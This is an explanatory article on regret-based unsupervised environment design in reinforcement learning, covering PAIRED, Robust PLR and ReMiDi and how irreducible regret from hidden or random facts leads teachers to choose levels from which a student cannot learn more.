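# How irreducible randomness misleads task generators that seek high regret

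## Task generators that look for high regret

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The environment is usually a simulator, at least at first, and someone has to decide what goes into it, such as which mazes, roads or heaps of objects in a warehouse bin. An agent that trains on too narrow a set of tasks often fails on slightly different ones, but listing a wide enough set by hand takes a lot of work and still misses cases. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed using a second program to generate the tasks, and called the problem *unsupervised environment design* (UED). The second program, the *teacher*, generates a changing distribution of tasks, and the agent, the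 *student*, trains on them in the hope that it will learn to cope with tasks it has never met.

In most later work, the teacher looks for tasks with high *regret*, which is the gap between how well the student does on a task and how well the best possible policy would do.

### The student and its levels

In the maze task, the student sees only the few squares in front of it and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In the driving task, the student drives a car using camera images, earning reward for progress and losing some for sliding off the road.

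A *policy*, written π, is the student's rule for choosing actions: given the observations so far, how likely it is to turn left, brake and so on. The *return* is the total reward from one attempt (an *episode*), with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ a little below 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, reaching a goal is worth about 0.90 after 10 steps and about 0.37 after 100, so the student gets a higher return for reaching it sooner.

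A *value function* V(s) gives the return that a policy can expect from state s onwards. Nobody knows it exactly in a large environment, so a neural network learns to predict it, and the training program corrects the network by comparing each prediction with what happens next. The *temporal-difference error* is the size of that correction at step t:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Suppose the network predicts 0.50 at a junction, the student takes a turn that brings no immediate reward, and the network predicts 0.80 at the next square. The error is 0.99 × 0.80 − 0.50, or about +0.29, which means the student is doing better than the network predicted. Many teachers use these errors as a rough sign of how much a student still has to learn in a given maze or road.

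Both students also face *partial observability*, meaning they see only some of the facts that determine what will happen. The maze student cannot look over walls, and a camera may not show whether a dark patch is ice or water. A sensible policy therefore uses the whole history of observations and actions, so Dennis and colleagues gave their maze students recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step. The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of sets of states, actions and observations, along with rules for how states change and what the student sees of them, a reward rule and the discount factor.

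A setting θ of the *free parameters* specifies everything that can differ from one maze to the next (the walls, the goal, the starting square). On the road, θ covers the bends and the friction of each stretch. Each θ produces one concrete training task, called a *level*. Dennis and colleagues called the model with θ left open an *underspecified POMDP*, and *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares it to a level editor. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) points out that in the standard model the student does not see θ and has to work out from ordinary observations which level it is on, if it can.

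### Three ways to choose a level

UED is then a game between two players, a student and a teacher. The student tries to get the highest expected return on the levels it receives. The teacher picks levels that maximise a score chosen by the designer, so the choice of score largely determines what the student trains on.

A constant score makes all levels equally good, so the teacher draws them at random. This is *domain randomization*, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as the most naive form of UED. It has a decent record in robotics and is a harder baseline to beat than it looks. But randomly placed blocks rarely form anything like a maze, and the levels don't get harder as the student improves.

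A second option, called *minimax* training, is to score a level by how badly the student does on it. This soon goes wrong because the teacher can reliably push the return to zero by walling off the goal. In Dennis and colleagues' maze experiments, the minimax teacher drifted toward levels like this. They saw the same drift with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, where the teacher applied extra forces to the joints. They raised the limit on the teacher's strength over 300 training iterations. Once the minimax teacher reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

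The third teacher maximises regret:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π\*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here U(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and π\*_θ is the best policy for that level. Without discounting, the regret is 0 on a maze that the student has mastered, because the student and the best policy both get 1. On a solvable maze that the student completes three times in ten, the regret is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. On a maze with the goal walled off, the regret is again 0, because both get 0. A regret-maximising teacher therefore has no incentive to propose impossible or easy levels.

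With discounting, a student that fails both a 10-step maze and a 100-step maze has a regret of about 0.90 on the first and 0.37 on the second, so the teacher scores more with the short one. Dennis and colleagues concluded that, in general, maximising regret favours the easiest level the student cannot yet do. Once the student learns that level, its regret there disappears and the teacher has to move on to something harder. This produces a curriculum without anyone having to define difficulty.

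### Where the regret game ends up

A *minimax regret policy* is a policy whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. Leonard Savage proposed this rule in decision theory in 1951, for choices in which nobody knows the odds. Jiang illustrates it with an ice-cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. The first three columns of figures give the profit in dollars, and the others are calculated from them.

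| Order | Cold | Warm | Hot | Average | Worst profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 150 | 600 |
| Medium | 200 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 250 |
| Large | 100 | 300 | 750 | 383 | 100 | 200 |

A vendor who treats the three kinds of weather as equally likely, as in domain randomization, orders medium. A vendor who looks only at the worst profit also orders medium. A vendor who uses minimax regret places the large order, because it never leaves the vendor more than 200 dollars short of the best profit possible that day. The large order would seem unwise if hot days were rare, but minimax regret doesn't take into account how likely each kind of weather is.

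The connection with UED comes from the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. The first term of the regret formula does not depend on the student's policy, so whenever the student raises its return on a level, it lowers the teacher's payoff by the same amount. Suppose the game is at equilibrium and the student's largest regret on any level is R. The teacher must be drawing only levels with regret R, since otherwise it could gain by switching to one. Any other policy must have an average regret of at least R over the levels the teacher draws, or the student would have switched to it. That policy therefore has a regret of at least R on at least one level. No policy has a better worst case than the student's, so the student's policy is a minimax regret policy.

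Dennis and colleagues also show that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, under two assumptions. The rewards for success must be clearly separate from the rewards for failure, and some single policy must succeed on all of those levels. The second assumption is reasonable for ordinary mazes but strong elsewhere, because a single policy has to act correctly on every level using only the student's observations.

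None of this shows that training reaches the equilibrium. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) state in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that their theorems describe what holds at the equilibrium and do not guarantee convergence to it.

### PAIRED

To compute regret, a teacher needs the best policy for each level, and in general nobody has it. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the system that Dennis and colleagues built, uses a second student as a substitute. The *protagonist* is the student that the designers actually want to train. The *antagonist* is a rival on the teacher's side. The teacher itself, the *generator*, is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning like the other two. One round goes as follows:

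1. The generator builds a level. In the maze it places the student, then the goal, then one block at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's return from the antagonist's and treats the difference as the regret.
4. The protagonist updates its policy to shrink the difference, while the antagonist and the generator update theirs to widen it.

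Both students score 0 on a walled-off maze, so the generator gets no reward. The same happens on a solvable maze that neither can solve yet. The antagonist cannot do better in expectation than the best policy, so the expected difference in scores is a lower bound on the true regret, as Jiang notes.

In the first experiments, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 40% of trials on a hand-designed labyrinth that no student had seen in training, compared with 10% for students trained with minimax and 0% for those trained with domain randomization. On a second hard maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

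The guarantee is more fragile with three players, though, because the proof requires the antagonist and the generator to jointly make the best possible response to the protagonist. Otherwise the players can get stuck, as in Jiang's example where both students solve one level perfectly and the generator proposes only that level. There were also problems in practice. Mediratta and colleagues point out that the generator must set more than 169 parameters for a maze before it gets any feedback, and they found that its output often collapsed onto a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing simulator, where 12 control points define each track, the generator found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The protagonist fell behind and never recovered, and after 5 million steps it still could not drive simple round tracks. Mediratta and colleagues got much better results by rewarding variety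 in the generator's designs and having the protagonist imitate the antagonist.

### Robust PLR

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues dropped the learned generator. Their Robust Prioritized Level Replay (Robust PLR, or PLR⊥) draws many levels at random and keeps the high-regret ones in a buffer that holds up to K levels. Before each episode, the program chooses randomly between two branches.

On the first branch, the program draws a new level at random and has the student play it without learning, only to estimate the student's regret. If the estimate is high enough, the level replaces the lowest-scoring one in the buffer. On the second branch, the program picks a level from the buffer, favoring high scores, and the student learns from playing it. The program then rescores the level. A level that the student has mastered falls in the ranking and eventually drops out of the buffer.

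Robust PLR does not learn from the random levels, while the original version did. The reason for the change is theoretical. If only a share p of the training levels comes from the high-regret buffer, the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the best possible value by as much as 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p), where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, this gap can be as large as 1, the entire range of returns, so the bound is uninformative. Training on buffer levels alone reduces the gap to zero. On 20 simulated Formula One tracks, Robust PLR also did significantly better than the original version with half as many learning updates. In the mazes, both versions needed well under 250 million steps to surpass the results PAIRED reached after 3 billion.

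The random draw limits these methods, because the buffer can only hold levels that the draw turns up. ACCEL, the method from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes small random changes to levels already in the buffer, on the assumption that a near copy of a high-regret level will have high regret too. Selection made a large difference in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), where each problem combines a layout of rooms with a separately drawn task. Only 2.7% of the random combinations in a batch were solvable, and Robust PLR and ACCEL beat domain randomization by a wide margin, mostly because they filtered out the unsolvable ones. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that replay methods still generally outperform learned generators, but fail as environments grow and useful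 levels become too rare to find by chance.

Robust PLR has no antagonist to stand in for the unknown best policy, so it must approximate regret another way. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) states that exact regret cannot be computed in complex environments and that working systems rely on proxies. These proxies use the student's own returns and value predictions. The theorems are about true regret, but in practice a teacher ranks levels by an estimate of it.

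### Chance and missing knowledge

The same moves in the same maze always lead to the same place, but many environments are partly random, and for those it helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and the meaning of a word. Even a perfect model of coin flipping can give only the odds of heads and tails. This uncertainty is *aleatoric*, which means that it comes from chance and more data will not remove it. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail, but that uncertainty is *epistemic*, which means that it comes from missing knowledge and can be removed by looking the word up.

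The border between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes of data which overlap on one measurement can separate completely once a second is available, which removes uncertainty that had looked irreducible. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes a similar point, that what counts as reducible depends heavily on how one defines knowledge. The road student's uncertainty about how the car handles on ice is epistemic, because practice will resolve it. But if the camera cannot show whether there is ice on the next bend, a million earlier bends will only teach the student how common ice is, and it will still have to guess about this one. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) use the term *aleatoric parameters*, written θ′, for the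 parts of a level's setting that stay uncertain given what the student has observed, however long it has trained.

The ice is still part of θ, and the teacher chooses whether to include it. The regret formula compares the student with the best policy for that exact level, ice included. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives a maze version in which two corridors look identical to the student and end in the same fork, but the goal is to the left in one and to the right in the other. Both levels can be solved, so the argument that a regret-maximising teacher avoids walled-off goals does not apply. What does such a teacher do when a level's outcome depends on chance, or on something the student cannot observe?

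## Regret that no amount of training can remove

Even if the teacher has the exact regret of every level, it can still choose levels whose regret is large and will stay large. This happens because the policy π\*_θ in the regret formula has to be right on only one level, while the student needs a single policy for all the levels it can't tell apart.

### Two mazes that look the same

Beukman and colleagues change the two identical corridors into T-mazes, where a correct turn at the fork earns +1 and a wrong turn earns −1.

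Let p be the probability that the student turns left, and ignore discounting. In the left-goal maze, its expected return is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The best policy for that maze turns left and gets 1, so the student's regret is 2(1 − p). In the right-goal maze, the same calculation gives 2p. A student that always turns left has a regret of 0 in one maze and 2 in the other, while a student that turns at random has a regret of 1 in both. The two regrets always add up to 2, so the larger one is at least 1. Turning at random achieves this minimum, so it is the minimax regret policy.

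A bigger network or another billion training steps cannot lower this regret, because a policy chooses its action from the history of observations and actions, and the two histories are identical at the fork.

Like the student, π\*_θ cannot see the goal. In the left-goal maze it is the policy "turn left", which the student could also follow. It does well because the formula evaluates it only on the maze it happens to suit.

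A student that trains on only one of the mazes learns to turn towards its goal, and its regret falls to zero. When the teacher uses both mazes and a share q of the levels has the goal on the left, the student's best policy is to turn towards the likelier side every time, and its average regret is twice the smaller of q and 1 − q. That is 0.2 for a 90/10 mix and 1 for an even one. The *irreducible regret* of a distribution of levels is the lowest average regret that any policy available to the student can reach on it. In the T-mazes it peaks at the even mix, and Beukman and colleagues conclude that a theoretically sound regret-maximising method will settle on that mix.

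### Splitting regret into two parts

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for separating the irreducible part of regret from the rest. The paper is mainly about agents that learn to pursue the wrong goal, such as a simulated mouse that heads for the corner where the cheese usually is. An appendix extends the results to students that cannot observe which level they are in.

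Write Λ for the distribution of levels, E_θ for the average over levels drawn from Λ, and U(π, Λ) for a policy's average return on them. Each maximum below runs over the policies available to the student. The average regret is then

Regret(π, Λ) = E_θ[max_π′ U(π′, θ)] − U(π, Λ)

Now add and subtract max_π′ U(π′, Λ), the average return of the best single policy for the whole distribution:

Regret(π, Λ) = [max_π′ U(π′, Λ) − U(π, Λ)] + [E_θ[max_π′ U(π′, θ)] − max_π′ U(π′, Λ)]

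The first bracket is the student's shortfall from the best single policy, which training can in principle reduce to zero. The second bracket does not contain π, so training cannot change it. When the shortfall is zero, only the second bracket remains, so it is the irreducible regret defined above.

The two terms in the second bracket differ only in the order of averaging and maximising. The first term uses the best policy for each level and then averages the results, while the second uses the single policy that does best on average. If the student can observe θ, a single policy can act as the best policy for each level would, so the two terms are equal and, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove, the irreducible regret is zero.

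Take a half-trained student that turns left 60% of the time, and give it three different mixes of T-mazes:

| Levels with the goal on the left | Average regret | Shortfall | Irreducible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The student has nothing to gain from the even mix, which has the highest regret, and the most to gain from the mix with only left-goal mazes, which has the lowest. Even with correct regret values, a teacher that ranked these mixes by regret would put them in exactly the wrong order.

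Missing knowledge doesn't always cause irreducible regret. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) show in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* that when several physical states fit the same observations, the irreducible regret is zero exactly when at least one action is optimal in all of those states that have nonzero probability. For example, if both corridors led to a goal on the left and differed only in the colour of a wall behind the goal, the student would lose nothing by not knowing which corridor it was in.

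For a choice between two actions, Meng and colleagues also give an exact formula. Let δ be the amount by which the first action beats the second in a given state, negative where the second is better. The irreducible regret is then

½(E|δ| − |E δ|)

In the T-mazes, turning left beats turning right by 2 when the goal is on the left and loses by 2 when it is on the right. For an even mix the formula gives ½(2 − 0) = 1, and for a 90/10 mix it gives ½(2 − 1.6) = 0.2, as before. If δ has the same sign in every state, the two terms cancel and the regret is zero. So the regret comes from hidden facts that would reverse the choice, and it grows with how much the choice matters when they do.

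### What the missing information is worth

Decision theorists call the second bracket the *expected value of perfect information*. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* gives the same formula, the average of the best utilities minus the best average utility, and credits it to Raiffa and Schlaifer. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) explain in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* that it is the expected benefit of learning all the unknowns before making a decision. In public health, their field, such calculations help to decide which uncertainties are worth the cost of a study.

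Suppose the road student earns a return of 8 if it slows down before a bend, with or without ice. If it holds its speed, it earns 10 on a clear road and 0 on ice. Its camera cannot show whether the road is icy. The table gives the average returns for different amounts of ice.

| Bends with ice | Hold speed | Slow down | Know in advance | Irreducible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 8 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
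| 20% | 8 | 8 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 8.4 | 0.4 |

The last column also shows how much a perfect ice sensor would add to the driver's average return. This is largest at 20%, where the two choices are equally good. At 5% the sensor is worth much less, because holding speed is nearly always right anyway. A high figure would be a good reason to fit a sensor to the car, but not to give the same driver more training on the same bends.

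In longer tasks, the student can sometimes find out what it needs to know by taking extra steps. For example, suppose a T-maze gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 for a wrong turn, and the direct route takes 10 steps. A sign off to one side shows the correct turn, but visiting it adds 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, a student that reads the sign always reaches the goal and gets about 0.74, compared with an average of about 0.45 for guessing. π\*_θ takes the direct route to the goal and gets about 0.90. The student therefore has a regret of about 0.16, even though it does as well as possible with the information available to it.

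Ordinary mazes also produce a little regret that training can't remove. A student that sees only the nearest squares has to explore, while the best policy for one particular maze goes straight to the goal. If rewards are discounted, the time spent exploring counts as regret, even for a student that explores as efficiently as its view allows.

### Guessing a coin before and after the toss

In the simplest level of this kind, the student guesses the result of a fair coin flip without seeing it and earns 1 if the guess is right.

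If the designer includes the result of the toss in θ, there are two levels, one for heads and one for tails. The best policy for each level guesses correctly and gets 1. If the levels come up equally often, the student averages 0.5 however it guesses, so its average regret is 0.5. If the simulator instead tosses the coin after the guess, there is only one level. Every policy averages 0.5 on it, so the regret is 0.

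The two versions are the same task for the student, which sees the same things, has the same two actions and wins equally often in both. Nobody could tell from a log of its observations, guesses and rewards which version it had been playing. Its shortfall is 0 in both, and only the irreducible regret differs. Suppose instead that the coin lands heads 70% of the time. A student that guesses heads 70% of the time wins 58% of the time, while always guessing heads would win 70%. Its regret is 0.42 if the result belongs to θ and 0.12 if the toss comes later. In both versions, 0.12 of the regret comes from a mistake that training can correct.

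The definition of UED lets a designer put random events either in the free parameters θ or in the environment itself. Dennis and colleagues let the free parameters change at every time step, and they also let the environment be random once those parameters are fixed. They give extra forces on a robot as an example of free parameters. If θ lists every push in advance, the best policy for that θ leans into each push before it arrives. If the simulator generates the pushes at random, the best policy can only keep the robot generally steady. Two designers could therefore build the same robot with the same odds of being pushed and get different regrets for the same behaviour, depending on where they put the pushes.

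Many settings fall in between. Jackson and colleagues describe the *expected value of partial perfect information*, the most someone could expect to gain from learning one of the unknowns while the others stay uncertain. A designer who puts the bends of a road into θ and leaves the ice to chance gets an irreducible regret of this kind, with the bends as the known part. Moving a fact out of θ and into chance can lower the irreducible regret but cannot raise it, and it leaves the shortfall unchanged if the odds stay the same.

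### Random seeds

Many generators build each level from a *seed*, a number that starts a sequence of pseudo-random numbers, so the same seed always produces the same level. This makes the seed a convenient choice for θ. But if the program also uses that sequence for later events, such as which chest holds the treasure or when a guard turns round, the seed determines those events too. The best policy for a given seed then chooses actions that suit the outcomes of those events before they can be observed.

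Say an episode contains ten fair coin guesses worth one point each. If the seed fixes the coins, the best policy for each seed scores 10, but the best possible student averages 5 over many seeds, so its average regret is 5. With twenty guesses in each episode, the average regret is 10. If the program instead tosses new coins in every episode, the regret is 0 for either number of guesses. When the seed fixes the coins, a teacher that compares generators by regret will therefore favour the one that puts more chance into its levels, regardless of what else a student could learn from them.

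If the student trains on a fixed set of seeds and every seed has a recognisable layout, it can memorise which coins go with which layout. The levels are then distinguishable, so their regret is not irreducible in the strict sense. Enough training will remove it, but the student will have learned only answers that don't help on a new seed.

Using separate seeds avoids both problems. One seed builds the layout and belongs to θ, and the program draws a second seed in every episode for the chance events. The designer still has to decide which seed sets each fact, and in a T-maze the position of the goal looks like part of the layout.

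### Comparing the student with its equals

Irreducible regret remains even if the teacher tries to make the comparison fair by comparing the student only with policies that have the same information, at least when that restriction is taken literally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define regret using only the policies available to the student, but the formula can still pick a different one of those policies for each level. "Turn left", for example, needs no more information than the student has.

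The reply works only if the student is compared with one benchmark policy across all the levels it cannot tell apart, and scored only by how far it falls short of that policy. The best single policy depends on how often each level comes up, so someone has to specify those probabilities.

Letting the teacher choose the distribution does not change the worst case, because the teacher can choose a distribution containing only one level. The best single policy for that distribution is the best policy for that level, so the shortfall equals the regret. Against a student that turns at random, for example, a teacher that picks only the left-goal maze gets a shortfall of 1, the same as the old regret. In general, the shortfall on a distribution is never more than the average regret on it, which is never more than the largest regret on any one level. A distribution containing only the level with the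 largest regret reaches this limit, so the largest shortfall over all distributions equals the largest regret over all levels.

The designer must therefore get the odds of the hidden facts from outside the game, for instance from how often the goal is on the left where the student will be used. The designer can then merge the two T-mazes into one level with a random goal, and let the teacher vary the corridor's length and anything else the student can see. The same fix applies to the coin guess if the simulator tosses the coin after the student guesses.

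To do this, the designer has to know which facts the student cannot observe, and sometimes that depends on what the student does, as with the sign. The designer also needs reliable odds for those facts and a way to calculate the benchmark, the best possible return. In the fully visible mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, a standard algorithm finds the length d of the shortest path to the cheese, and the best possible return is γ^(d−1). A shortest-path calculation doesn't give the best return for a student with a narrow view, because that student's best policy must weigh all the mazes that fit what it has seen so far and decide where to look next.

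Merging the levels also changes what the guarantee covers. The original minimax regret policy for the T-mazes turns at random and averages 0, whatever the odds that the goal is on the left. Suppose the designer fixes those odds at 90%. The best policy for the merged level always turns left, with a regret of 0 on that level and an average return of 0.8. But in a maze with the goal on the right, it falls 2 short of the best return, whereas the original guarantee would have limited the loss to 1. The new guarantee is more useful than the old one if the odds are right, but it offers no protection if they are wrong. If the designer had them backwards, the policy would average −0.8.

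Beukman and colleagues show why another attempt to equalise the information fails. This approach measures regret afresh at each point in the episode, with the student and the benchmark starting from the same history. In their example, the student bets $100 on whether it is in level A or level B, after seeing a signal that points to the correct level 99% of the time. Following the signal earns $98 on average in either level, a regret of 2. If the comparison restarts after the signal, both levels are still possible, and minimax regret ignores the odds that made the signal useful, so the 1% case counts as much as the 99% case. The minimax regret policy from that point therefore bets at random, which gives it a regret of 100 in the game as a whole.

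Keeping the original comparison also has a drawback. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when the student can observe the level, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best average return on any distribution of levels where it might be used. When the student cannot observe the level, the bound loosens to ε + g, where g is the minimax regret over all levels minus the irreducible regret of the distribution where the student will be used.

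In a setting with 90% left-goal mazes, g is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The policy that turns at random falls exactly 0.8 short of the best average return. The bound is weaker still if the teacher can choose between T-mazes and ordinary mazes but the student will be used only on the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues give their ordinary mazes a reward of 0.9. If some policy could solve them all without regret, g would be 1, which is more than that reward. A student that never reached the goal in any ordinary maze would still satisfy the guarantee, provided it turned at random in the T-mazes.

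## When the teacher keeps choosing levels that teach nothing more

Beukman and colleagues argue that a teacher with exact regret values can produce a student that meets the minimax regret guarantee but cannot solve ordinary mazes. In this problem, which they call *regret stagnation*, the teacher keeps presenting levels whose regret cannot fall any further, even though the student could still learn from other levels.

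### Why training stops early

At equilibrium, the teacher presents only the levels with the highest regret. Some of those levels may have irreducible regret, and the student has nothing left to learn from them. The minimax criterion depends only on a policy's largest regret, so two policies with the same largest regret count as equally good, even if one does far better on every other level. Neither the teacher nor the student gains by changing its strategy, so learning stops, although the student could still improve on levels that the teacher never presents.

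In an example from Beukman and colleagues, the teacher can choose between T-mazes, where the reward is +1 or −1, and ordinary mazes, where the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. However the student behaves at the fork, at least one of the two T-mazes has a regret of 1 or more. An ordinary maze never has a regret above 0.9, even if the student never finds the goal. A teacher that always picks the level with the highest regret therefore never presents an ordinary maze, before or at equilibrium. The student learns to turn at random at the fork, and its behavior in ordinary mazes depends on how its network was initialized.

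This is a real loss because the two kinds of maze look different, so a single policy could turn at random in the T-mazes and also solve the ordinary ones. The theorem that a minimax regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible doesn't apply here, because no single policy succeeds in both T-mazes.

Raising the reward in the ordinary mazes would only delay the problem. Suppose solving one gave a reward of 2. An untrained student would have a regret of 2 there, so the teacher would start with ordinary mazes and the student would learn. Once the student solved half of its attempts at each maze, its regret would be 2 × 0.5 = 1, no higher than in the T-mazes, and the teacher would have no reason to keep choosing ordinary mazes. For a reward R above 1, ignoring discounting, the minimax guarantee ensures only a success rate of 1 − 1/R, because the teacher ignores every level whose regret is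 below the irreducible regret of the T-mazes.

### Solving the game again on the remaining levels

Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy called *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*. The student and teacher first play the usual game to equilibrium. The designer then freezes the student's behaviour on every history that can occur in the levels the teacher chose, removes those levels from the teacher's choices, and has the two play again on the rest. The designer repeats this until every level has come up in some round.

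To write this down, let Θ′ be the levels from earlier rounds, π the student's policy so far, and T_π(Θ′) the set of histories that can occur when π plays those levels. In the next round, the student may use any policy π′ that satisfies

π′(a | τ) = π(a | τ) for every history τ in T_π(Θ′)

The teacher may use any level outside Θ′, and its payoff is still the student's regret.

With the two kinds of maze, the first round ends with the teacher choosing an even mix of T-mazes and the student turning at random. The second round keeps the random turn fixed and lets the teacher choose only ordinary mazes, so the student gets to practise them. Its largest regret over all levels is still 1, but it can now solve ordinary mazes too.

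In each round, the student's regret on the earlier levels cannot change, because its behaviour there stays the same. Its largest regret on the other levels cannot rise, because the student can always keep its old policy. By applying this argument to each round in turn, Beukman and colleagues prove that the final policy is still a minimax regret policy for the full set of levels, and that no round raises the largest regret on the remaining levels.

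The theorems don't guarantee the best possible result on those remaining levels, because the frozen behaviour can prevent it. For example, a third T-maze might look the same as the other two but have its goal on the left, with a reward of only +0.5 for turning left and −0.5 for turning right. Always turning left would give a regret of 0 there. The frozen random turn has an average reward of 0, so its regret is 0.5. Turning left more often would reduce that regret, but the freeze prevents this change because it would raise the regret in the right-goal maze above 1.

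The word "Bayesian" refers to another theorem. At every history the student can reach, it takes the same actions as a policy that holds some belief about which level it is in, updates that belief by Bayes' rule, and acts optimally given that belief. But the belief starts from the teacher's mix of levels, which need not match how often the levels occur in reality. A Bayesian level-perfect policy would therefore still turn at random even if 90% of real T-mazes had the goal on the left.

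A simpler proposal would require the policy to be minimax regret on the set of levels that fit each possible history. Beukman and colleagues show that such a policy may not exist. Suppose two levels look the same at first, look different after one step, and have different best first actions. After the second observation only one level fits, so the policy meets the requirement for that history only if its first action was the best one for that level. The two histories therefore require different first actions, but the student has to act before it can tell the levels apart. Freezing only the histories that earlier rounds could produce, and leaving the others open, avoids this conflict.

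### How ReMiDi works

The algorithm that carries out these rounds is ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions). In its ideal form, each round goes as follows:

1. The program creates a new teacher and a new policy.
2. The teacher draws a level and the student plays it. While the student's history could have occurred in an earlier round, it follows the policy from that round, and otherwise it follows the new one.
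3. If the whole trajectory could have occurred in an earlier round, the program ignores it. If not, the teacher and the new policy both learn from it.
4. When the two reach equilibrium, the program stores them and starts the next round.

The program stops when every level has come up in some round. That could take as many rounds as there are levels, and nobody has a reliable way to tell when a round has reached equilibrium. Beukman and colleagues therefore tested a version that runs a fixed number of rounds of fixed length, with Robust PLR as the teacher and a new buffer for each round. The maze experiments had four buffers of 256 levels, and each new buffer started after 1,000 replays.

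The program also has to keep old levels, and copies of them, out of the new buffer. When it draws a random level, it takes the student's actions there and repeats them on every level in the earlier buffers. If the observations match all the way through on any of those levels, it rejects the new one. Otherwise, it follows the usual Robust PLR procedure and adds the new level if its regret is high enough. By the fourth maze buffer, it may have to compare each new level with 768 old ones.

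It is important to compare what the student sees rather than the maps of the levels. In the experiments, the T-mazes had randomly generated boundaries, so no two in the buffer had the same map, although they all played identically. A program that compared maps would have kept accepting new T-mazes.

The tested version also uses a single neural network for all rounds and updates it only on the parts of a trajectory that differ from earlier levels. This preserves the old behaviour only approximately, because changing a network's weights for one situation can alter its behaviour in another. Beukman and colleagues mention occasional retraining on the old buffers, but chose the simpler option.

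All of this works because their environments are deterministic once the level is known. For random environments, they suggest adding the random seed to θ so that the replayed actions always give the same result. This can also add irreducible regret for the early rounds to work through. If sensor noise also made the camera images slightly different for every seed, no two histories would match exactly, and the program would accept every new level as distinguishable. Their other suggestion is to learn a model of how likely each history is in the earlier rounds, and to count a history as new if its probability falls below a threshold.

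### Six levels and two actions

Beukman and colleagues used perfect regret as the score for both the standard method and ReMiDi, to test the best version of each. In the small games and the mazes, the program could calculate the best possible return exactly, so errors in estimating it cannot explain a failure there.

The first experiment was a game with six levels, in which the student makes one choice between actions A and B. The rewards were as follows:

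| Level | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| 4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| 6 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

When each of the six levels had its own observation, ordinary minimax regret training reduced regret to zero on all of them. In the second version, levels 1 and 2 shared an observation, as did levels 3 and 4, and levels 5 and 6.

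The rewards determine the lowest regret that the student can guarantee on each pair of levels. On levels 1 and 2, choosing A with probability a gives regrets of 0.2a and 1.4(1 − a). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at a = 7/8, where both are 0.175. Levels 3 and 4 mirror the first two, so the lowest guaranteed regret there is also 0.175. On levels 5 and 6, the student's best option is to choose at random, which gives a regret of 1. A minimax regret policy may therefore have a regret of up to 1 on the first four levels, nearly six times the 0.175 that the student could guarantee.

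Over 50 random seeds, the standard teacher quickly settled on levels 5 and 6 and stopped presenting the others. Its student never reached the lowest possible regret on those other levels. With ReMiDi, the teacher also began with levels 5 and 6 but then had to choose from the rest, and the student reached the lowest possible regret on all three pairs. Beukman and colleagues note that the standard method would fail less severely if its teacher were slower or had an incentive to vary its choices, but it would still waste much of the training on levels from which the student could learn nothing more.

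### T-mazes and blindfolds

The maze experiments compared ReMiDi with Robust PLR and a version of Robust PLR that scored levels by low return instead of regret. Each randomly generated level had a 50% chance of being a T-maze, and the rest were ordinary mazes with 25 randomly placed walls. The student saw a 5 × 5 window of squares. After training, Beukman and colleagues tested the student on a standard set of mazes it had not seen.

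Robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on the test mazes. ReMiDi used T-mazes for its first buffer, rejected them afterwards, and solved more test mazes than either alternative.

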